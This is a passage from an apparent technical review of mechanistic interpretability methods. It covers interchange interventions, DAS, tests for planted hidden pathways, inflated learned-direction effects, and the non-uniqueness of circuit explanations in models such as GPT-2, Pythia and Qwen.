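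Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. The interventions included whole-state patching, average differences and several versions of DAS. Many were deliberately oversized, up to five times the average difference, so the number that used a planted pathway doesn't estimate how often interventions use such pathways in ordinary research.

### Distance does not identify the wrong mechanism

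An obvious way to find suspicious successes is to measure how far the edited state is from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural state and a local-PCA distance, which is the distance from the edited state to a flat surface fitted to its 30 nearest natural states.

They scored each measure by AUROC, which here is the chance that a success that used a planted pathway has a larger distance than a genuine one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

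On the gender task, both distances had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model and for every pathway design, so the successes that used a planted pathway were usually closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. Neither distance had an AUROC above 0.62 on either task. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can trigger a pathway, while changing the answer through the network's own mechanism often takes a larger edit.

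An AUROC of 0.21 is useful only if the ranking can be reversed, and a researcher with an unfamiliar network wouldn't know whether to reverse it. On verb agreement in the Pythia models, the distances performed close to chance, and the reversal on the gender task may reflect how sensitive Liu and Chen made the pathways. Grant and colleagues' own procedure, which adds the unnatural part of an edit to other natural states and checks whether the output changes, was also inconsistent, with AUROCs from 0.23 to 0.87.

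Researchers still defend their results by measuring how far an edit moves the hidden state from its original value. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that edits at the newline after a model's answer changed the confidence it then stated. Edits one token later moved the hidden state about as far but had no such effect. This is good evidence that disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect, but it can't rule out that edits at the newline activate a dormant pathway.

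### The Hidden-Pathway Contribution test

Liu and Chen's alternative is to look at the layers after the intervention. Their Hidden-Pathway Contribution test (HPC) measures how much of the answer depends on neurons being outside their usual range:

1. For each later perceptron neuron, record its range on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.2% of values.
2. Run the intervention and record LD, the logit difference between the two answers.
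3. Run it again, but force every neuron that leaves its range back to the nearest limit. Call the new logit difference LD_Π.
4. Compute

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_Π)) / median |LD on ordinary prompts|.

If the intervention gives a logit difference of 4, forcing the neurons back lowers it to 1, and ordinary prompts typically have a difference of 3, then HPC = (4 − 1)/3 = 1. Divergence that has no effect on later layers is harmless and gives an HPC of 0.

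For the three designs in which the pathway pushes individual neurons out of range, HPC's average AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model. These scores are less impressive than they sound because HPC tests for exactly what these designs produce. For the simplest design, HPC switches off the new units, which is almost the same operation that determined the correct labels. Liu and Chen therefore treat these designs as a sanity check. The scores are also somewhat unstable. Pooling the GPT-2 gender successes, instead of averaging over configurations, gave AUROCs of only 0.68 to 0.77, and rerunning one configuration on a different GPU lowered its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76.

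When every neuron stayed within its natural range, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. An example from Grant and colleagues shows why such cases are hard. Suppose a network computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and h₁ and h₂ are equal on every input, so they always cancel. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1, exactly the source's output. Both 1 and 3 are natural values for these coordinates, so checking each one separately finds nothing wrong. The unnatural part is that h₁ and h₂ differ.

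Liu and Chen tried to detect such combinations by first moving each later layer's activity towards nearby natural activity. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. On the gender task, it reached only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B, which is no better than guessing. HPC might also miss a parasite feature that steers through a direction the network normally uses, because later neurons could then behave as they do on ordinary inputs.

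### DAS finds the planted pathways

DAS should use a dormant pathway whenever that is the easiest way to produce the predicted answers. Liu and Chen trained it on models that already contained the pathways. The table gives the share of successes in which the pathways supplied more than half of the final logit difference, for the three designs that push neurons out of range:

| Task | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
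|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 90–95% | 81–91% | 86–97% | 95–100% |
| Verb agreement | 0.2–7% | 17–26% | 46–47% | 47–76% |

The shares are lower for verb agreement, where the networks' own signal is strong, but higher in the bigger models. DAS used the in-range pathways much less often, in 6% to 25% of its successes on the gender task.

They also ran a restricted DAS that could not use the direction found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions along which the hidden states vary most. On the gender task, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, and 76% to 100% of those successes came mainly from the planted pathways. A researcher who saw only the success rate might take it as evidence of a second, weaker representation of gender.

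A penalty can steer DAS away from the pathways. Liu and Chen's version penalises unnatural activity in the later perceptron layers, whereas Grant and colleagues' acts on the edited state itself. On GPT-2's gender task, Liu and Chen's penalty cut the share of successes that relied on the pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. It was much less effective for restricted DAS, which cannot use the real mechanism and so has little to find besides the pathways. At least 92% of the remaining successes there still relied on them. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only on GPT-2, and it may not work as well on larger models.

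### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied HPC to the same four models without planted pathways. They measured the share of successes with an HPC above 1, meaning that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical ordinary logit difference. This share was at most 0.8% in the GPT-2 and Pythia models and zero in Qwen2.5-7B for whole-state patching, average differences and ordinary DAS.

Restricted DAS gave more mixed results. In Pythia-6.9B, when it had to avoid only its usual direction and the single direction of greatest variation, none of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. This is probably because the real signal is spread over more directions than the restriction removed. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement and 10 of 71 on gender had an HPC above 1. All of these came from edits at the last token in layer 20, and they involved neurons that are normally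 active but had left their usual range.

Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because no one can switch off an unknown pathway to check. Forcing neurons back into range can also change what other components contribute, which may make the dependence look stronger than it is. Ahmad and colleagues found that such changes were linear only while the original signal stayed within its natural range, so the changes caused by an extreme edit are harder to predict.

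The low counts elsewhere suggest that standard interventions don't often rely on strong pathways that push individual neurons out of range. In the models with planted pathways, an HPC above 1 picked out 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that pushed neurons out of range this way. But it caught at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways, so these could be common in unmodified models even though the counts are low. The test also covers only perceptron neurons at the last token, on two or three simple grammatical tasks, in models with at most 7 billion parameters. It could easily miss a pathway that runs through attention, or one just strong enough to tip a close decision.

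## Learned interventions with larger effects than the whole state

A learned swap replaces part of a hidden state, while whole-state patching replaces all of it. In published results, the learned swap often changes the output more than whole-state patching does, contrary to what one would expect.

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared ways of choosing a single direction to swap, using 29 grammatical tasks and nine sizes of Pythia model. In one task, the base "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and the source "The authors near the senators" with "are". The score is the rise in the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. In Pythia-1b, whole-state patching averaged 4.23, the best probe 3.66, and DAS 10.74. A score of 4.23 means the odds were multiplied by about 69, and a score of 10.74 means they were multiplied by about 46,000.

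Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a similar excess with movie reviews. They looked for a direction in Pythia-1.4b that separates positive reviews from negative ones, and scored the effect of intervening on each candidate as a percentage of the effect of switching the whole review. A probe's direction scored 71.1%, and a DAS direction scored 109.8%.

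Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, trace most of the extra effect to the objective used to train the direction rather than to the network. They also calculate that the CausalGym result is typical. At each of the nine model sizes, the median ratio of DAS's score to that of whole-state patching is between 2.1 and 3.1.

### Whole-state patching as a reference

Whole-state patching involves no training, so it can't add anything the network didn't compute on the source input. Its effect at a location is therefore a natural baseline for judging any learned swap there.

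Theory determines this reference value at some locations. The model computes its output from the last layer's hidden state at the last token (the final state), so copying all of that state must give exactly the source's output. Copying every position of one layer must also do so, if the two inputs have the same length. Tanyel and Ayvaz call the resulting change in log odds the total effect. A single position in the middle of the network usually carries only some of the information, so the effect of whole-state patching there has to be measured.

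### How a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ be the source's hidden state minus the base's. Let w be the gradient of the output, a list of how strongly the log odds respond to each coordinate of the state. To first order, meaning that the response is treated as a straight line, moving the state by v changes the output by w·v. Whole-state patching moves it by Δ, so its effect is w·Δ. A swap along a direction d of length one moves the state only by (d·Δ)d, so its effect is

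e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ).

The moves along a complete set of orthogonal directions add up to Δ, so their effects add up to w·Δ. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the effects of the others add up to a negative number.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two coordinates. The input changes only the first one, so Δ = (1, 0), but the output responds equally to both, so w = (1, 1). The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between them:

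| What the swap copies | How far the state moves | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The part along (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The part along (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The variable lies along (1, 0), and a swap along that direction has an effect of exactly 1. The halfway direction has a larger effect only because it also moves the second coordinate, which the input never changes, by 0.354. The remaining direction has a negative effect because it moves the second coordinate the opposite way. So the larger effect doesn't mean that the halfway direction isolates the variable better.

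In general, if θ is the angle between w and Δ and is less than 90°, the largest effect of any one direction is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. This is 1.207 at 45°, 1.5 at 60° and 3.38 at 80°. At 90° the whole state has no effect, but the halfway direction still does. With w = (0, 1), for instance, its effect is ½. This has the form of the dormant pathway in the three-neuron network.

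DAS has to use the same direction d for every pair of inputs, so its average effect is dᵀMd, where M is the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ) over the pairs. The largest average effect of any direction is M's largest eigenvalue, while the average effect of the whole state is the sum of all M's eigenvalues. If every pair has the same w, the angle formula still holds with Δ replaced by its average.

But if the pairs need different directions, patching along a single direction may have a smaller average effect than patching the whole state. Suppose w and Δ are both (1, 0) for one pair and both (0, 1) for another. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1 on each pair, but patching along any single direction has an average effect of at most ½.

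### Which direction training selects

DAS normally minimises cross-entropy, −log p(predicted answer). Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to the correct answer for the source input. Copying the whole final state reproduces that probability, giving a loss of 0.22. A direction that raises the probability to 99% has a loss of 0.01, so training favours it even though the model itself assigned only 80%. Tigges and colleagues trained their direction to maximise a difference in logits, which has no upper limit.

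Methods that don't use the output are not optimized toward larger effects in this way. For example, if every pair changes the state along the same line, the difference between the average states of the two classes points along Δ. By the formula above, intervening along that direction has an effect of exactly w·Δ.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and fourteen models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks covered grammar, sentiment, facts and indirect object identification. They trained single directions at the final state from the same random starting points and changed only the objective. Here 100% is the total effect:

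| Training objective | Effect of the learned direction |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 164–300% (medians for the fourteen models) |
| Match the source run's probabilities for every next token | 91–106% (medians for the fourteen models) |
| Squared error from the total effect | Typically within 3% of the total effect |

The second objective comes from CDAS, a variant of DAS for steering models proposed in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*.

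In 1,124 combinations of model and task, a separate search found a direction whose effect clearly exceeded the total effect. Cross-entropy DAS also exceeded the total effect in 1,096 of these. All but one of the 28 exceptions came from tasks in which the base's answer was "ever", to which the models already gave a very low probability. Making such an answer even less likely barely reduces the cross-entropy loss, so training stopped short of the maximum effect.

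In thirteen of the models, on tasks with two possible answers, the angle formula used the angle measured before training to predict the largest effect with a median error of 2.1–5.6%, depending on the model. At the median angle of 79.7°, the formula gives a largest effect about 3.3 times the total effect. The fourteenth model, Gemma-2-9B, limits the size of its logits, which makes the first-order estimate less accurate.

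A more favourable explanation for an excess is that the direction isolates the variable. The source might differ from the base in a second way that pushes the output towards the base's answer, and a direction that left out this difference would have a larger effect than the whole state. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, the subject's noun often changes along with its number, as from "minister" to "senators". Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the six tasks so that only the number changed, and DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 combinations of model and task. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. They acknowledge that these tests can't rule out a second feature tied to the plural form itself.

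### Inside the network

Tanyel and Ayvaz next compared the two kinds of swap on 78 of the tasks in the six smallest models. They tested 18,221 locations, each of them one part of the sentence at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of these locations, typically by 14% of the total effect.

One example is the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", paired with a negative version. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 produces 9% of the total effect, while copying only its component along the DAS direction produces 86%.

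Patching a location alone could underestimate its effect if the location matters only in combination with another. The study therefore used a stricter reference, which was the larger of the effect of patching the location alone and the effect it adds when patched along with one other part of the same layer. The DAS effect still exceeded this reference at 15,998 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS showed a significant positive effect and the stricter reference did not. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect, but one in ten was above 43%.

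Much of the excess comes from changes in attention. The last position's attention to a word depends on the hidden state at that word, and a learned direction can raise this attention where the real change of input would not. To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the swaps with all later attention weights frozen at their base-run values. The effect of DAS at "cherished" fell from 86% to 9%. Across all locations, freezing removed 58% of DAS's excess, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

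They also changed the training target. Training to match the total effect worked at the final state but not here, because a single location normally produces only part of that effect. The learned directions still exceeded the effect of whole-state patching by a median of 9% of the total effect, compared with 11% when trained with cross-entropy. The excess mostly disappeared when they were trained to match the effect of whole-state patching at the same location.

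That result shows that the objective controls the size of the effect, but it doesn't validate the new directions. Many directions can have the same effect, and training to match a reference effect size will produce one that matches it.

Directions chosen without training can also have larger effects than the whole state. Excluding indirect object identification, the average change of state gave 88% of the summed effect of whole-state patching, the average gradient gave 93%, and the direction halfway between them gave 211%.

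### What the published scores measure

Only DAS consistently beats whole-state patching in CausalGym's published tables. It does so in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, compared with 112 of 1,740 entries for the other methods.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the released code mistakenly swaps the token positions of the base and source. The error affects 19 of the 29 tasks and had lowered the scores of the simpler methods. When they corrected it and re-ran five models, the difference of averages scored a median of 96–98% of whole-state patching on those tasks, and probes scored 96–100%. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as much. Most of its lead over a good probe is therefore an effect that the network doesn't produce at that location. Arora and colleagues had suspected that much of the lead came from DAS's access to the outputs during training, because DAS also did well on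 control tasks with arbitrary answers.

DAS had not found better locations either. In each layer, patching the whole state at DAS's best location had about as large an effect as patching it at the best location for whole-state patching.

The comparison supports part of what Arora and colleagues concluded from their maps. For sentences such as "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown any", they inferred that Pythia-1b moves information about the negation from "No" to "that", then to "has", and then to the main verb. Whole-state patching has its largest effects along the same path. But from layer 6 onwards, DAS also has an effect of 110–140% at "No", where whole-state patching has an effect of at most 6%. Someone with only the DAS map could conclude that the model still relies on "No" in those layers.

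The sentiment result is less secure. When Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the original code on Pythia-1.4b, the DAS direction scored 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. None of the seven models they tried had an interval entirely above 100%. The code also trains the direction at the adjective but scores it at every position, so training never directly optimized the effect that the published number measures.

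IIA can miss an inflated effect because it counts successes without measuring the size of the effect. If whole-state patching makes the source's answer ten times as likely as the base's, and a learned direction makes it a thousand times as likely, both count as one success. At the final state, DAS had an inflated effect in 1,103 combinations of model and task. Its IIA was significantly higher than that of whole-state patching in 555 of them, so IIA can reveal the problem, but in 317 others both methods scored 100%.

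This matters for benchmarks that rank methods mainly by accuracy. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found that DAS was the best method for locating causal variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) then reported substantial improvements from methods that use non-linear functions. Those methods may locate variables better, or may only be better at producing the required answer.

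### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose reporting every learned effect alongside whole-state patching:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location, alone and together with one other part of the layer. Use the larger value, with a confidence interval.
2. If this reference is clearly above zero, report the learned effect divided by it. Attribute any clear excess over 1 to the direction that training chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the location.
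3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention frozen. The whole check takes at most five runs of the model per test pair once the second part of the layer has been chosen. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, as percentages of the total effect. The last row comes from a different prompt, about a doctor who uses the word "vaccination":

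| Location | DAS | Whole-state reference | Ratio | Share of the DAS effect removed by freezing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 53% | 54% | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 86% | 10% | 8.5 | 89% |
| Final state | 298% | 100% | 2.98 | 0% |
| "very", layer 12 | 49% | about 0% | – | 12% |

The DAS effect at "sweet" is no larger than the network's own effect there. The network produces no clear effect at "very" that DAS could exceed, and attention explains little of the DAS effect there.

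### Where the comparison falls short

The additive rule is a first-order approximation. It describes the final state well, but DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 locations inside the network, mostly by changing attention. The check doesn't depend on the approximation because it compares two measured effects.

Swapping states at only some positions can also produce more than the total effect. In Pythia-410m, copying the whole states at a review's adjective and verb produced up to 121.7% of the total effect, because a run that mixes two inputs can shift the output further than expected from either input alone. A score above 100% at such a location is therefore not necessarily inflated. The reference can also be too low, since it misses any effect that requires three or more parts of a layer together.

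Whole-state patching measures only a net effect. If a state held two real signals that cancelled each other out, the reference effect would be near zero, and a direction that isolated one of them would fail the check. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the network passes on only the net effect. This is a good reason not to claim that the location normally drives the answer, but it doesn't show that the direction represents nothing.

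A direction with a ratio of 1 can also be unfaithful. The misleading direction in the three-neuron network has the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass the test. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the DAS direction in GPT-2's residual stream had a larger effect than the whole state, so it would fail, even though there is good evidence that the network uses it.

Finally, the reference works only when the high-level model predicts the source's own answer. That rules out the swap from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, where the predicted answer, 81, is not the answer to either sum. A researcher could instead use 20 + 61 as the source, since its answer is 81. But then the predicted answer is 81 whether the swap copies only the carry or the entire answer, so it no longer tests whether the network represents the carry separately.

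## Several explanations that pass the same test

An explanation is identifiable if the test it passes rules out every incompatible explanation. Linear swaps do not make the carry in Llama 3.1 8B identifiable, because an explanation in which the carry is worth 7 passes them about as easily as one in which it is worth 10. A flexible alignment map makes this problem worse, but incompatible explanations can pass the same test even when a researcher trains no map and checks every case.

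Rival explanations can differ on the algorithm, for example whether a network adds by carrying digits or by rotating helices. They can also describe the same algorithm but place it in different parts of the network.

### Three ways to compute XOR

XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two yes-or-no inputs, p and q, and is true when exactly one of them is true. Suppose a network computes two yes-or-no variables from p and q, then combines them into the answer. There are 16 yes-or-no functions of two inputs, so there are 256 ways to choose the two variables in order. In 84 of these, some final step gives XOR on every input. In 60 of the 84, one of the variables is already the answer or its opposite. The other 24 come down to three methods, if we ignore the order of the variables and whether each one stores a fact or its opposite:

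| First variable | Second variable | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| p | q | Do they differ? |
| p but not q | q but not p | Is either true? |
| At least one of p and q | Not both | Are both true? |

All three methods give the same outputs but compute them differently. If a fault fixes the second variable at "false", the method in the top row outputs p, the one in the middle row outputs "true" only when p is true and q is false, and the one in the bottom row never outputs "true".

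Looking inside the network helps, but it may not single out one explanation. A neuron that computes p + 2q has a different value on each of the four inputs. A researcher can group those values to read the neuron as p, q, "at least one", or any other of the 14 functions that aren't constant. Swaps can eliminate some of these readings, but more than one may remain.

In 2025, Maxime Méloux and others studied networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. They looked at circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that reproduce its behaviour on a task. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), Méloux's team found that several circuits, several interpretations and several causal alignments could all meet the field's criteria at once. So neither of the usual strategies gives a unique answer. A researcher who finds a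 circuit first may be able to interpret it in several ways, and one who proposes an algorithm first may be able to locate it in several parts of the network.

Toy networks may exaggerate the problem. XOR has four inputs, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source inputs on which a false explanation could fail. A language model has far more inputs, but it also has far more places where a false explanation could happen to match.

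### Different parts with the same effect

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for rival locations in three pretrained models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* with the intermediate answer "Simba" and the final answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the values they had when the model answered only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the values of 12 random neurons in the same way never did.

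Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every subset. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. For the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B, four of the 12 neurons were enough to change the answer.

A signal spread over many neurons would explain this at least as well as two separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so any subset with a large enough total could change the answer. Suppose each of 12 neurons shifts the logit difference by 1. If the right answer leads by 4.5, it takes five neurons to overturn it, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If it leads by 7.5, it takes eight, and any two sets of eight must overlap. Consistent with this, separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing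 some of the data.

Part of the effect was also plain disruption. Copying in the neurons' values from a two-step question unrelated to Simba typically removed 85% to 92% of the right answer's lead.

A second experiment shows that a causal effect may reveal little about what neurons represent. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had no such effect, and the result held on new questions. But giving the 12 neurons their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on the neurons, but there was no sign that they held information about the particular country or city.

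### Are the rivals really different?

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. They had five Pythia models continue a repeated sequence, for example by giving D after "A B C D … A B C". They used common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but each worked about as well on the other kinds of token. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the token groups alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

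As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that did use different components, and the same procedure detected the difference. They conclude that circuit search picks one of many interchangeable subsets, so a difference in structure is not evidence of a different mechanism.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) found rival explanations that are harder to reconcile. The study searched for the circuit behind indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, using thousands of combinations of settings taken from published software. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a usable circuit, 47.9% placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 43.6% mainly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

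Some of this disagreement comes from comparing large circuits with small ones. Among circuits of the same size, pairs disagreed about the layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the search results weren't simply random. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Makou and colleagues varied the inputs with a fixed search method, while Mahale varied the method. But a researcher can't assume that two circuits for the same task are interchangeable without testing them.

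### Is a unique explanation necessary?

One reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it makes good predictions and allows control. This is reasonable when the competing explanations differ only in where in the network they place the mechanism. An engineer who can change an answer through either of two sets of neurons loses little by knowing only one, unless the aim is to disable the behaviour completely.

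It is less convincing when the algorithms differ. The three methods for XOR give the same output on every ordinary input but differ in what happens when a part fails, which is the kind of thing people want a mechanistic explanation to predict. A unique answer also matters when an explanation is used as evidence. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale's results suggest that two competent analysts could use the same tool on the same model and file contradictory statements.

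Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so the fit of a proposed explanation is well defined. Even so, two incompatible explanations could fit the available evidence equally well.

Another reply is to add stricter criteria, such as preferring the smallest circuit, until only one explanation is left. In the *Lion King* example, that preference would select four neurons, even though the effect builds up gradually across the whole group. Any such criterion needs to be justified, because the one explanation it leaves may be wrong.

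Researchers could also stop counting two explanations as rivals if every network that implements one also implements the other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats such explanations as equivalent, and tests the idea on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. The researchers built 100 networks for each algorithm and compared the networks' hidden states, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. The score was high for networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

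This method is a promising way to separate small differences from large ones. For a real language model, however, it creates its comparison networks by altering components outside a known circuit, so if several circuits fit the behaviour, the result may depend on which one the researcher starts from.

### Two inputs that always agree

An explanation can also match a network perfectly on a limited set of inputs while attributing the output to the wrong variable. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which it copies to the internal variables x₃ and x₄ respectively. The output copies x₃, and nothing uses x₄.

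Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Someone proposes that the network copies its *second* input to the output through one intermediate variable, Y. They align the high-level model's input with x₂ and Y with x₃. The high-level model predicts the right values for both inputs. If they set x₃ to 1 on the input (0, 0), the network outputs 1, as predicted. Every other intervention on Y also produces the predicted output, so the high-level model is a valid abstraction of the network on these inputs, even though x₂ has no effect on the output.

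The error appears only on inputs such as (1, 0), where the network outputs 1 and the explanation predicts 0. No swap between (0, 0) and (1, 1) can reveal it, because x₃ has the right value whichever input it came from.

Attaching a condition to the explanation, such as "valid when x₁ = x₂", would prevent the wrong prediction for (1, 0), and explanations that hold only for typical inputs can be useful. But the condition would not make the false explanation faithful, because the output comes from x₁ even when x₁ and x₂ are equal.

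### Sorting inputs into buckets

In that example, the explanation has a perfect score on the inputs tested. In practice, a researcher is more likely to get an IIA of 70% or 80%, which could mean that the explanation is roughly right everywhere or that it is right on some inputs and wrong on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to find out:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network gets right, so that ordinary mistakes don't count against the explanation.
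2. Find an alignment for a high-level variable, using DAS or whole-state patching.
3. Swap between every pair of inputs in both directions, and link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted answer. Then search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. This is the target bucket, and the remaining inputs form another.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to. If it succeeds, the boundary probably reflects a real difference between the inputs.

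They first tried this on GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned on a logic task. The input was six tokens, and the answer was

(A and B) or C,

where A and B each say that a certain pair of tokens differs, and C says that another pair matches. Each was true half of the time, and the network was 99.7% accurate. Li and colleagues deliberately started with a high-level model that had only one variable, the final answer. DAS aligned it almost perfectly at the end of the prompt. At an earlier position, in layer 7, it found an alignment with an IIA of about 0.78.

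The buckets explained the score. "A and B" was false for almost all inputs in the target bucket and true for those in the other. When "A and B" is false, the formula simplifies to C, so a direction that holds only C looks just like one that holds the answer.

A short calculation supports this reading. Suppose the swap copies C and nothing else, and A, B and C are independent. If C is true in the source, which happens half of the time, the network answers "true", as predicted. If C is false, the predicted answer is the source's value of "A and B", but the network uses the base's value. Each is true with probability ¼, so they agree with probability 1/16 + 9/16 = 5/8. The expected IIA is therefore

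½ + ½ × 5/8 ≈ 0.81,

close to the 0.78 that DAS found. A score that looks like a fairly good match for the answer is about what a perfect representation of C would produce.

Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the high-level model as a separate variable. DAS located it almost perfectly at one position and partially at an earlier one, where a second round of bucketing split it into A and B. They conclude that the network computes (A and B) or C rather than the equivalent (A or C) and (B or C). The near-perfect alignment favours this conclusion, but searching for "A or C" and "B or C" would test the alternative more directly.

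### When a high score within a bucket means little

Li and colleagues report a high IIA within both buckets of the logic task, but the score in the second bucket is almost no evidence that the explanation is faithful. In that bucket, "A and B" is true, which makes the answer "true" whatever C is. A swap between two such inputs should leave the answer unchanged, so even a swap that has no effect on the network will pass.

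The same problem affects their experiment on facts about cities. They trained a version of DAS on Llama 3.1 8B to change the language spoken in a city without changing other facts, such as its continent. The IIA on new examples was only 14.3%. Bucketing found groups of almost entirely English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so these scores don't show that the subspace represents English or Spanish faithfully. The buckets do help to show what went wrong, since swaps between different languages mostly failed.

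A third experiment is more convincing, because the predicted answers differ within the target bucket. Gemma 2 2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by tracking the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of all pairs of inputs were linked, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last. A classifier based only on position selected inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one based on features from a sparse autoencoder reached 98%. Other researchers had already noticed by hand that the hypothesis fails in the middle of the list, and the method found this automatically.

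### Combining several high-level models

If one explanation works only on some inputs, another may work on the rest. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. They tested seven high-level models, each with one intermediate variable that was either one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total.

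DAS could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, the best partial matches were for X + Y and for Z, which suggests that the network tends to add the first two numbers before the third. None of these matches was perfect, so the researchers proposed that the network is at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

A combined model expresses this by assigning each input to one of the high-level models. It might say, for instance, that the network adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, and adds Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6. Inputs that fit none of the candidates go to a trivial model whose only variable is the total. The trivial model has a perfect IIA at every layer, but it says nothing about how the network reaches the total. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report two numbers:

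- **Faithfulness** is the IIA.
- **Strength** is the share of inputs assigned to a model other than the trivial one.

To combine candidate models, researchers run swaps between all pairs of inputs and set a minimum interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For each model, they collect as many inputs as they can while keeping IIA at or above that minimum. They assign the largest group to its model, remove those inputs, and repeat the process with the rest.

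Combining models helped most when the required IIA was high. On a second task, with 64 logical expressions, single models could explain at most half of the inputs if every swap had to succeed, while one combination explained 75% and another 88%. When the required IIA was only 80%, single models covered every input, so combining them could not increase coverage.

Reporting coverage is a clear improvement on a single average. But the method chooses each group based on which swaps succeed, then reports the success rate of those same swaps. More candidate models give it more ways to find a good fit. In the extreme case, each group could contain a single input with its own high-level model, and then no swap within a group could fail. A rule for predicting the groups, like the classifier in the bucketing method, would make the result more credible. Without one, a combined model can't be used to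 predict which algorithm the network will use on a new input.

### Stating the assumptions

Most of these rivals survive because the test relies on an assumption that it doesn't check. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make causal claims about networks should state such assumptions openly, as economists do when they estimate the effect of a policy. They would require a paper to:

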